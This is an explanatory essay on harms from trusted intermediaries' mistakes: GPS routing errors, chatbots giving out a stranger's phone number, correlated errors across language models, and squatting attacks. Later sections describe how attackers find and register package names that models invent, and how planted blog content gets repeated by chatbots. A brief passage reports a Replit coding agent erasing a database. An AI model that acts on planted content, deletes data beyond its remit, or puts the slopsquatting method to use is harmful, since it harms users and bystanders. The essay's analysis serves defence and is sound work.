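# Harms from a trusted intermediary's mistakes rather than the user's own

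## What it means for the intermediary to make the mistake

An intermediary is a person or system whose answer a user acts on instead of finding the answer out independently. A navigation system is an intermediary when a driver turns where it indicates, and so is a chatbot when a customer rings the number it supplied. People often rely on intermediaries, which saves effort and usually works. When the answer is wrong, though, the user suffers from a mistake that began somewhere else, and may have no way to notice it. Psychologists, doctors, geographers and security researchers have all studied such mistakes, mostly separately. Two car journeys show how they differ from a user's own mistakes.

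A Swedish couple left Venice for the island of Capri but arrived in Carpi, an industrial town in northern Italy some 400 miles from Capri. Fox News reported that they had misspelled their destination on the car's GPS, which correctly took them to the town they had typed.

On Christmas Day 1998, a 57-year-old man from Hamburg followed his BMW's navigation system down a ferry ramp at Caputh, in eastern Germany, and into the Havel River. The system located the car correctly, but its map, according to UPI (1998), showed a bridge where there was only a ferry. The car sank in about 13 feet of water, and everyone in it survived.

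The Swedish couple made an own error, a mistake that the user originates, such as a typing slip or a misread map. The Hamburg driver acted on an adopted error, a mistake that the intermediary originates and the user acts on. The couple knew the right answer and could have compared it with the name on the screen, but the driver had no right answer to compare with the map. He could learn of the mistake only from his surroundings, and he drove on past flashing red lights and warnings from other people. An exploited error is a mistake that a third party foresees or discovers and profits from, as when an attacker registers a software package under a name that language models tend to invent.

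The class depends on where the mistake started, which can differ between two very similar journeys. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* mentions a Briton who ended up in a German place called Rome. If he picked the wrong Rome from a list, the error was his own. If he entered "Rome" and the device chose the German one without telling him, he adopted the device's error. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), a study of news reports about navigation accidents by Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, counted the choice of a similar but wrong destination as a technological cause in eight incidents, and a ferry line shown as a road in three. An American tourist in Iceland typed "Laugarvegur" instead of "Laugavegur", a main road in Reykjavik, and drove six hours to a fishing village. The BBC's *Lost tourist finds fame after Iceland GPS mishap* treats the extra "r" as his slip. If he had copied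 the misspelling from a hotel booking, he would have adopted the error, with the booking service as the intermediary.

### From wrong answer to harm

An adopted error leads to harm in several steps. The intermediary produces a wrong answer, an interface delivers it, and the user accepts it and takes an action that causes harm. Different people can intervene at different steps.

The people who build the intermediary can prevent the wrong answer, as whoever compiled the map could have done at Caputh. For chatbots, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people handle wrong AI answers, names retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them, and human review before an answer goes out. A correction at this stage protects every later user. At the delivery link,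 the interface designer chooses how to present the answer. An unmarked route line across water looks the same whether or not the bridge exists, but the designer can attach a source, mark the doubtful part of an answer, give a confidence figure or withhold the answer.

Acceptance is the user's link, and it has several parts. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Each can fail without the others. A user may doubt an answer and follow it anyway, check it and miss the mistake, or reject it without finding anything wrong. Skepticism also needs a trigger, either an answer that looks odd or the user's knowledge that answers of this kind, such as citations or figures, are often wrong. Someone trying to get a refund or find a hotel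 is not looking for either reason to doubt the answer.

After a user accepts a mistake, other people may still step in before the user acts on it, if they are there and there is time. At Caputh, passengers and passers-by warned the driver. At Kingswear in Devon, South Hams Today reported, police had to oversee lorries reversing almost a mile up a lane because satnavs had sent them to a ferry that could not take their weight. The last link depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The couple in Carpi asked for directions and drove on to Capri. The BMW stayed in the Havel until divers retrieved it, and river traffic stopped for two hours, so the false bridge also delayed boat crews who had never seen the map.

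### How a language model comes to invent a fact

Someone can find a false bridge in a database and delete it, but a language model's mistakes are often harder to locate. A hallucination, which is a plausible output with no basis in fact or in its sources, comes from the same procedure as a correct answer.

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) explains to lay readers that the model does not consult an address book.

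Suppose a user asks a model for the WhatsApp number of a particular Spanish pharmacy. The training text contains many Spanish mobile numbers, so the model almost always gets the format right, nine digits starting with 6 or 7. It assigns most of the probability to the correct digits if the training text linked the pharmacy with its number often enough, or if the system has just retrieved the pharmacy's website. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over many candidates but still produces one digit after another until the number is complete. That number may belong to a stranger or to nobody. Developers can reduce such inventions by training models to output "I don't know" when the answer is uncertain and by connecting them to a search engine, but neither measure rules them out.

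This also explains why the invented number reads like a true answer. The grammar, format and helpful tone come from patterns that are abundant in the training text. Only the digits depend on a fact that is scarce there, and a reader can't tell from the digits where they came from. Blanchard and colleagues observe that correct and hallucinated responses can both be fluent, confident and rhetorically coherent. A shop assistant who is unsure of a number hesitates or looks it up, so the customer notices the doubt. Rueda points out that a chatbot's even tone removes that signal. Readers commonly catch falsehoods because they sound implausible, but the process that generates a chatbot's answers selects for plausibility.

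### Misuse, deception and planted content

Some harms look like adopted errors but have another origin. One is misuse, where the user applies a correct answer to something it does not cover. Some satnavs at Kingswear showed the ferry crossing as a road, and a lorry driver who trusted one adopted its error. Suppose instead that a satnav for cars correctly showed the ferry as the most direct way to Dartmouth. A haulier who followed it in a heavy lorry, past the weight-restriction signs, would have misused a correct answer, though both drivers would end up reversing up the same lane.

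Deliberate deception differs from a mistake in purpose. A taxi driver who tells a visitor that a hotel has closed, to collect a commission from another hotel, knows that it is open. The visitor may lose exactly as much as they would from an honest mistake. But the remedies differ, because an intermediary that made a mistake has no stake in keeping it, while a deceiver has a reason to work around whatever check the user adopts. A wrong answer alone does not prove deception, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

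With planted content, a third party writes a falsehood and puts it where the intermediary will pick it up. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT and Google's Gemini soon repeated as true. The AI safety researcher Linda Petrini, whom Rueda quotes, describes a criminal version in which fraudsters post fake customer-service numbers online and Google's AI summaries display them. The intermediary's mistake in these cases is accepting false content too readily. When someone exploits an error instead, the intermediary produces the falsehood itself, and the exploiter waits where it sends users.

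### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the WhatsApp number of a pharmacy that has none, and the chatbot gives one. The user was wrong to assume the number existed, but acts on a number the chatbot supplied. The user has therefore adopted the intermediary's error, though the user's own error invited it. If the user instead supplies the false detail ("my appointment is on the 14th, isn't it?") and the chatbot agrees, the mistake is the user's and the intermediary has failed to correct it. In an experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Kaate and colleagues examined whether users adopted an answer that an AI-generated persona, a simulated customer for product research, had fabricated to an unanswerable question. A plain statement that no data exist can change what users do in such cases, but Blanchard and colleagues think an organisation's chatbot is unlikely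 to offer one unprompted.

A user who ignores a specific warning is harder to excuse. In Caputh, the driver went past a stop sign, flashing red lights and people who were warning him. The bridge on the map was still the map's mistake, but after adopting that error he added a failure of his own at the acceptance link. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself, may explain some of his persistence. How much blame he deserves depends partly on how specific the warning was. The red lights at the top of the ramp were about that ramp, while the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, the notice made no difference to whether medical students took diagnostic advice.

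The RISKS Digest (1999), a long-running mailing list about computer hazards, summarised press reports that give another version of the Caputh story, in which the system failed to tell the couple that they needed to wait for the ferry. If that is right, the intermediary misled them by leaving something out, which the definition still covers. Research on automation distinguishes commission errors, where a person acts on wrong automated advice, from omission errors, where a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert.

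AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, fit the definition less well. An agent may wrongly conclude that a set of files is obsolete and delete them before anyone reads the conclusion. Luján Mora cites the case of a coding tool from the company Replit that erased a database. Whatever caused that deletion, an agent with such powers can destroy data before its user has seen any conclusion to doubt. Strictly, no user has acted on an answer. The acceptance seems best placed earlier, when the user gave the agent its permissions and so accepted its later conclusions in bulk. The chain is then shorter. The developer can prevent the wrong conclusion, the user can restrict what the agent may touch, and a backup can limit the harm.

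### One phone number for several businesses

In August 2026 an angry woman messaged Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an online pharmacy order. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono*, reported that Fernando received at least eight such calls and messages between August and October. One person wanted a used mountain bike, another asked about an order of mangoes in Toledo, and a third wanted to know where to get a car cleaned. Where Fernando could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, though in one case ChatGPT gave his number to a Russian cook looking for restaurant work.

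Nobody has established why the models give out his number. Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that Petrini finds it plausible that the assistants retrieve numbers that web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, suggests that the models may instead generate the number without drawing on any business record. Language models do not pick numbers evenly, he notes in Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), and some sequences come up repeatedly. If the models picked evenly from the nearly 200 million possible Spanish mobile numbers, their wrong answers would be spread too widely for several strangers to contact the same man.

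Neither explanation fits perfectly. A previous owner of the number would explain calls meant for one firm, but would less easily explain calls meant for a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Pure invention would explain the variety, but only if models from two companies tend to produce the same digits. Radar Digital adds that an ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which is evidence against a live page but much weaker evidence against old text in the training data. Google itself pointed to a possible hallucination. The classification is the same under either explanation, because even if an old directory once listed the number correctly for some company, a model that presents it as the current number of a different business introduces a new mistake.

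The callers adopted the chatbot's error, but Fernando had not asked a chatbot anything. The definition specifies who makes the mistake and who acts on it, but not who is harmed. Some of the harm fell on users, including a woman who sent a stranger her name, her photograph and an enquiry about laser treatment for menopause symptoms. The rest fell on Fernando, a bystander who had seen no answer he could question and had no way to stop the messages before they arrived. Futurism described a similar case in which Meta's chatbot kept giving strangers the number of Rob Price, a journalist at *Business Insider*, also for unclear reasons. Petrini notes that Fernando can ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under European data protection law, but this remedy is available only after the calls have started.

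Fernando told the pharmacy's customer the truth. A less honest owner of the same number could have exploited the error she had adopted by asking for her card details to "process the refund".

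## How the risk changes: error rate, detection and shared mistakes

An intermediary usually changes both how often an answer is wrong and how often the user notices. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, c the chance that the user catches the mistake, and L the loss if the user does not. A mistake does harm only if the user misses it, so the expected loss per decision is e(1 − c)L. If L is the same whoever makes the mistake, relying on an intermediary lowers the expected loss only when e(1 − c) is smaller with the intermediary than without it.

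In an invented example, a user working alone gets 10% of answers wrong and catches 60% of those mistakes, perhaps because they look odd. The uncaught mistakes affect 4% of all decisions. An intermediary gets only 3% wrong, but its wrong answers look like its right ones, so the user catches only 10% of them. Uncaught mistakes then affect 2.7% of decisions, so the user is better off relying on the intermediary, despite missing a larger share of the mistakes.

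| Who answers | Wrong (e) | Caught (c) | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 10% | 60% | 4.0% |
| Intermediary | 3% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Intermediary, user never checks | 3% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Less accurate intermediary | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Less accurate intermediary, better checked | 5% | 25% | 3.75% |
| Careful user alone | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |

Worse checking can't reverse the result here by itself, since even a user who accepts every answer unread is harmed by only 3% of them. A modest rise in the intermediary's error rate can reverse it, because the break-even rate is about 4.4%. An intermediary that errs 5% of the time, half as often as the user, does more harm than the user working alone, unless the user catches more than a fifth of its mistakes. The result also reverses if the user catches more than 73% of their own mistakes, or if an adopted error does one and a half times as much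 harm as one of the user's own.

A user can achieve a high c by rejecting every answer, but that also discards all the right ones. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis of whether a person or a machine should detect faults, therefore counts false alarms as well as misses. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) adds a penalty each time the advice contradicts the user's first judgement, because the user has to work out which is right. An advisor only slightly better than the user may not be worth that effort.

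The single figure for e also hides how much the error rate can vary between questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that users may know how an AI system performs on average but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. An average of 3% could mean 1% on nine-tenths of questions and 21% on the rest. The user in the example would do far better alone on that last tenth, but cannot tell which questions belong to it.

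### Better answers, less checking

People tend to check less when they expect fewer mistakes, so c depends on e. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model of the time AI saves, predicts that beyond a certain threshold, improving the AI will not lower the rate of uncaught mistakes, even among workers who judge its reliability correctly.

A simple model shows how a more accurate intermediary can save the user time without reducing harm. Suppose the intermediary makes mistakes at rate e, and each uncaught mistake loses the user L. After t minutes of checking, a fraction exp(−kt) of mistakes remains, where k measures how easy the answers are to check. If each minute costs the user w, checking is worthwhile until k × e × exp(−kt) × L = w, when another minute would cost as much as it saves. The uncaught rate, e × exp(−kt), is then w/(kL), which doesn't depend on e. With invented values of k = 0.2,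 w = $1 and L = $500, the uncaught rate is 1%. The user spends 11.5 minutes checking an intermediary that errs 10% of the time and 5.5 minutes checking one that errs 3% of the time, so the better intermediary saves six minutes but the harm stays the same.

Making answers easier to check reduces both uncaught mistakes and the time the user needs. If sources or tests double k, the uncaught rate halves to 0.5%, and the user of an intermediary that is wrong 10% of the time needs only 7.5 minutes of checking. *Counting the Bandages* likewise predicts fewer uncaught mistakes and less total time when verification is easier. These are still predictions, since the paper's tests used AI reviewers and covered other parts of the theory.

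Underestimating e is much more costly than overestimating it. A user who believes that an intermediary with a 10% error rate errs only 1% of the time does not check at all and loses about $33 more per decision than necessary. A user who assumes that every answer contains a mistake checks for 23 minutes and loses only about $7 more than necessary. The extra loss is proportional to m − 1 − ln m, where m is the true error rate divided by the assumed one. The paper uses an expression of the same form to argue for erring on the side of suspicion.

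### One mistake and a thousand users

Suppose 1,000 people need the answer to the same question. If they work it out independently, with the rates in the first example, about 40 of them are harmed, with a standard deviation of about 6. If they all ask an intermediary that gives everyone the same answer, nobody is harmed 97% of the time. The other 3% of the time, they all receive the wrong answer, about 100 catch it, and about 900 are harmed. Using the intermediary lowers the average number of people harmed from 40 to 27 but raises the standard deviation from 6 to about 154.

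The larger spread matters when the victims need the same ward, rescue service or insurance fund, because a hospital that copes with 40 cases at a time may not cope with 900. If a thousand people each buy the wrong light bulb, only the average loss matters in the long run. Unlike 40 unrelated slips, a shared mistake has a common source, so a single correction is enough if one of the roughly 100 people who noticed it can report it to someone able to fix it.

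Most real cases fall between these extremes. If each of N people has the same chance p of being harmed, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance in the number harmed is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For 1,000 people and a p of 4%, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 6 to 62. People's own errors are rarely fully independent either, since a confusing form leads many people to make the same mistake.

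### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The familiar worry, borrowed from farming, is that one unexpected shock will make them all fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even without a shock, and even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

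Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both, and the firms then choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second to choose gets the next name on the same list. If it used its own evaluator, who ranks the candidates independently, it would often get that evaluator's first choice. Under two conditions on how the rankings behave, they show that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither adopted it.

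This result depends on competition. The second firm suffers because the first has taken the best candidate. A drug dose that is correct for one nurse is still correct for the next, so the result gives no reason to think that the average of 27 in the earlier example is too optimistic. Even in hiring, the loss may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

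An average error rate also doesn't show who bears the mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often every system fails the same individual, divided by how often that would happen if the failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three should fail the same person one time in a thousand. If they actually do so one time in a hundred, the ratio is 10. When the researchers trained models for different tasks on the same examples, the ratio was generally higher than when they used separate samples from the same source. Building on a shared foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to different tasks, gave mixed results. For photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a common one. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed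 Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that deployed systems also tend to fail the same people, and that improving individual models mostly did not reduce this.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply to this concern, questions whether monoculture raises the risk of particular people being shut out everywhere. Some agreement is also legitimate, since several employers may reject the same applicant for a good reason. Shared factual errors, such as a wrong phone number or drug dose, are a clearer case of harm because no good reason could justify them.

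### How often language models share a mistake

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but this raises c only if the second is right where the first was wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

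p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims. They would both be wrong on 0.5% of those claims if their errors were independent, and on at most 5% if they were not. Across 15 openly downloadable models, the correlation between errors in text answers averaged about 0.25. At that correlation, the two models would both be wrong on 2.1% of the false claims. Disagreement from the less accurate model would then expose about 57% of the better one's mistakes, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

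Switching to a different developer's model may help less than it seems. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the rate of shared mistakes was only slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With a second method of reading the activity, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

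Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

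Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this overlap as a number of independent opinions. By this measure, k judges with an average error correlation of φ are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Their average correlation of 0.39 made them worth about 2.2 independent judges, while the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking a single model repeatedly provides even less variety, though its errors are not identical each time. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), runs of the same model had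 an error correlation of about 0.68, so ten runs were worth roughly 1.4 independent forecasters.

Pairwise figures can still understate how often all models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs. Asking another of the models would not have produced a correct answer to any of these problems. There were only 17 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

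Part of this overlap may only reflect hard questions, just as two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest question in an exam. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with an allowance for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply and sometimes reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own failures, so a mistake that all the models shared would make the question look hard, and they could not determine which explanation was right. Kohli measured difficulty separately, by the disagreement among 100 human annotators on each item, and found that it explained between 7% and 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main test. On that test at least, difficulty as people experience it explains little of the shortfall. The cause makes no difference to users, who receive the wrong answer together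 either way, but it matters for the remedy, since more varied models can't help with a question that is too hard for all of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. It is less clear how far people adopt these shared errors. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus did not detectably shift towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared. However, Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

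### Adding an attacker

The loss from a wrong answer also depends on whether someone has prepared a trap there. Let q be the chance of a trap, L₀ the loss without one and L₁ the loss with one. The expected loss per decision becomes e(1 − c)[(1 − q)L₀ + qL₁].

Suppose that a chatbot tells a programmer to install a software package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes, worth $2. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs malicious code that costs $20,000 to clean up. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. When q, the chance that an attacker has registered the name, is one in 10,000, the average cost of the mistake doubles to about $4. When q is one in 100, the average cost is about $202, even though the chatbot is as accurate as before.

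A trap also removes a warning. Without a trap, the user learns that the package name was wrong when the installation fails, just as the pharmacy's customer learned from Fernando that she had reached a stranger. The attacker answers the call or supplies a package that installs, so c falls at the same time as the loss rises.

Attackers can also exploit users' own errors by registering likely misspellings, which security researchers call typosquatting. But typing errors fall on many different names, since a ten-letter name has more than 500 misspellings one letter away. Suppose 10,000 people get a name wrong and registering a wrong name costs $10. If their errors are spread evenly over 500 misspellings, each registration catches 20 people, at 50 cents a victim. If the 10,000 are chatbot users and 40% of them receive the same wrong name, one registration catches 4,000, at a quarter of a cent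 each. The real gap is smaller because typing errors cluster around neighbouring keys. An attacker still has to guess which misspellings are common, but can find a chatbot's most frequent invented names by asking it questions.

Studies disagree about how consistently models repeat the same invented package names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes about package names and do not converge on a single invented name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five recent models for code nearly 200,000 times and found 104 names that all five invented. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, which fits the earlier finding. But they made up about 42% of all the times a model mentioned an invented name, so a few malicious packages registered under these names could exploit a large share of the mistakes. A single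 package could also reach users of several companies' models. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one repeatedly invented name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, though that count doesn't show how many people were deceived.

Registering a package name is free, so an attacker's main expense is finding the right names. Churilov put the cost of a search on this scale at about $1,160. That expense gives attackers a reason to choose the mistakes that most users share, so q may be highest where a trap would do the most damage. Churilov found that someone had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, but that average could understate the danger of the most common ones. Defenders can also reserve or block names that they know models will invent.

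### Costs outside the formula

The formula assumes that the user's own skill stays fixed. Someone who stops working out answers may become worse at it, and at spotting wrong ones. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. If years of reliance raised the user's own rate of uncaught mistakes from 4% to 8%, the intermediary's 2.7% would look like a bigger advantage only because the user had become more dependent on it.

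L also excludes losses to bystanders such as Fernando, so a user's decision can be sensible by this arithmetic and still leave someone else with a loss.

The comparison also assumes that the user would have made the decision anyway. Many people attempt a task only because the intermediary exists. A driver, for example, might not try an unfamiliar mountain road without a navigation system. Suppose that a user made one such decision a month alone and now makes ten with help. The rate of uncaught mistakes per decision falls from 4% to 2.7%, but the expected number rises from 0.04 to 0.27 a month, nearly sevenfold. The user may still be better off, because the nine extra decisions also bring benefits, which the formula does not count.

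## When attackers exploit the mistake

To profit from a mistake, an attacker has to know where it will send people and get there first. Getting there first often costs little on the internet. Anyone can buy an unused web domain, and Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can publish code on PyPI or npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript software, neither of which reviews a newcomer's first upload. People who request the wrong name then reach whoever owns it. Security researchers call claiming such names squatting. Types of squatting differ in what produces the wrong name, which affects how well an attacker can predict the name and whether the victim could have noticed it.

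### Typing slips, memory faults and misheard words

Typosquatting, the registration of likely misspellings, exploits the user's own error. A careful user can catch the mistake because they know the right name and can see the wrong one on the screen. Companies sometimes buy the misspellings first. Microsoft, for example, owns microspft.com and redirects visitors to its real site. But *Bitsquatting*, a study of a related attack, points out that such purchases give squatters a reason to register more variants in the hope of selling them.

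In bitsquatting, the user types the name correctly and the computer alters it, so rereading the typed address does not help. Memory chips store each letter as a string of bits, and heat, radiation or poor manufacturing occasionally flips one of them. Flipping the last bit of "n" (01101110), for example, turns it into "o" (01101111). Artem Dinaburg presented the attack in a 2011 Black Hat talk, *Bit-squatting*. The test used 31 domains, each one flipped bit away from one of eight legitimate domains. They received 52,317 requests in about seven months, or roughly eight a day each. A single flip can turn most letters into only four or five other usable characters, so an attacker can list every candidate domain but cannot predict whose memory will fail.

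Voice assistants also have to interpret what they hear, and their mistakes are less random. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) used 11,460 speech samples to study how Amazon's assistant mishears words, and found that some mistakes recurred consistently in repeated trials. An attacker can publish a voice app, which Amazon calls a skill, under the misheard name. Suppose a shop offers a skill called "Sale Finder" and Alexa regularly hears "Sail Finder". Whoever publishes "Sail Finder" gets the shop's customers, who said the right words and have no spelling to check. Kumar and colleagues also showed that an attacker can aim such a skill at a particular demographic group.

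### Package names that language models invent

Programmers install packages (bundles of ready-made code) by typing a command that contains the package's name. Slopsquatting means registering a package name that language models invent. The attacker finds such a name by asking a model ordinary programming questions and noting which recommended packages are missing from the registry.

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), it came out of a conversation about registries' logs of failed requests, which list the missing packages people have tried to install. An attacker could use such a log to see which invented names are worth registering, and a registry could use it to see which ones to reserve.

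*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual baseline. The researchers gave 16 models coding questions, about half taken from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and half written by a model from descriptions of popular packages. They collected 576,000 pieces of code and also asked each model to list the packages its code needed, since the code doesn't always show this. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% named a package that did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. These figures are lower bounds, because an invented name that a squatter had already registered would have counted as real.

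An attacker can exploit an invented name only if the model repeats it. The study repeated 500 questions that had already produced an invented name, ten times each. The model repeated 43% of the invented names every time and 39% of them never, so a few repetitions are enough to tell a persistent invention from a one-off. Restricting the models to their most probable next words slightly raised the rate of invented names. This suggests that the wrong name is often the model's most likely continuation, so cautious settings preserve it.

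Most of these names do not look like typing slips. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half differed from every real name by six characters or more. A filter for near-misspellings, a natural defence against typosquatting, would therefore miss most of them. About 9% were real JavaScript packages, so the model had confused the two languages. However, 81% of the distinct names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, which limits how many people an attacker can reach with a typical name.

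Spracklen and colleagues also tried to make models invent fewer package names. Retraining one model on answers that contained only real packages cut its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Supplying the same model with relevant package names before it answered cut the rate only to 12.2%. Looking up each name in the registry afterwards catches invented names that nobody has registered, but misses those an attacker has registered.

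### The figures for newer models

Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In the fourth version of the study, from November 2026, invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model, across 199,840 answers. The lowest rate, from Claude Haiku 4.5, is about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was 4.8%, so the wide gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading developers.

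The study's earlier versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1% and 127 names that all five models invented. People still repeat these figures, but the fourth version replaces them. Churilov had compared the models' answers with package lists from 2025, so packages that appeared later counted as inventions. Churilov had also mistaken module names for package names. For example, a Python programmer who has installed the package "opencv-python" writes "import cv2", so a model that writes the same has made no mistake. When Churilov checked every remaining name against the live registries, in two rounds, the rates fell by about a fifth and the shared list shrank to 104 names.

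Small models still invent package names more often than the leading models do. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an invention, and would have been 32.3% if the researchers had included modules that come with Python itself. The model with the highest rate, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, invented nearly half of the packages it named. People can run models of this size on their own computers, so a programmer who chooses one for privacy or cost may get wrong names much more often than someone using a leading model.

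Churilov's rates may also understate how often the newer models make these mistakes, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and developers may have trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and the ones it did answer may have been easier or harder than the rest. But none of the tests covered agents that can look up a package before recommending it, and such agents might avoid many of these mistakes.

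Outsiders cannot register some of the 104 shared names. Four are in a part of npm that belongs to an existing organisation, and PyPI blocks some names under its rules. When PyPI's security team and the security firm Socket reviewed the earlier, longer list, they found 53 names that an outsider could have registered.

Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a registered package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation often call a package by an informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same wrong name from the same pages. If so, some of these mistakes began with people, and the models repeat them.

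### Two names that spread

The best-known test of slopsquatting, Bar Lanyado's harmless package, used a name that people could also have guessed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool called huggingface-cli, which programmers install as part of the huggingface_hub package. PyPI had no package called huggingface-cli until December 2023, when Lanyado, a researcher at the firm Lasso Security, uploaded an empty one. Lanyado also uploaded a package under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. Lanyado counts the huggingface-cli package's 30,000 downloads as genuine, but *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news summary, gives a figure of more than 15,000.

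The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reported that, by February 2024, the installation instructions for a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba included the empty package. Hugging Face had also used the wrong name in one of its projects, and removed the name after Lanyado got in touch.

The Register blamed the downloads on bad advice from AI. The news summary is more cautious, since generated code, mistaken advice on forums and users' own errors could all have led people to the package. A programmer who already knows the tool as huggingface-cli might easily try that name without asking a model. The downloads therefore reflect an unknown mix of users' own errors and errors they adopted from others. Readers who followed Alibaba's instructions adopted the error from Alibaba, whoever first made it.

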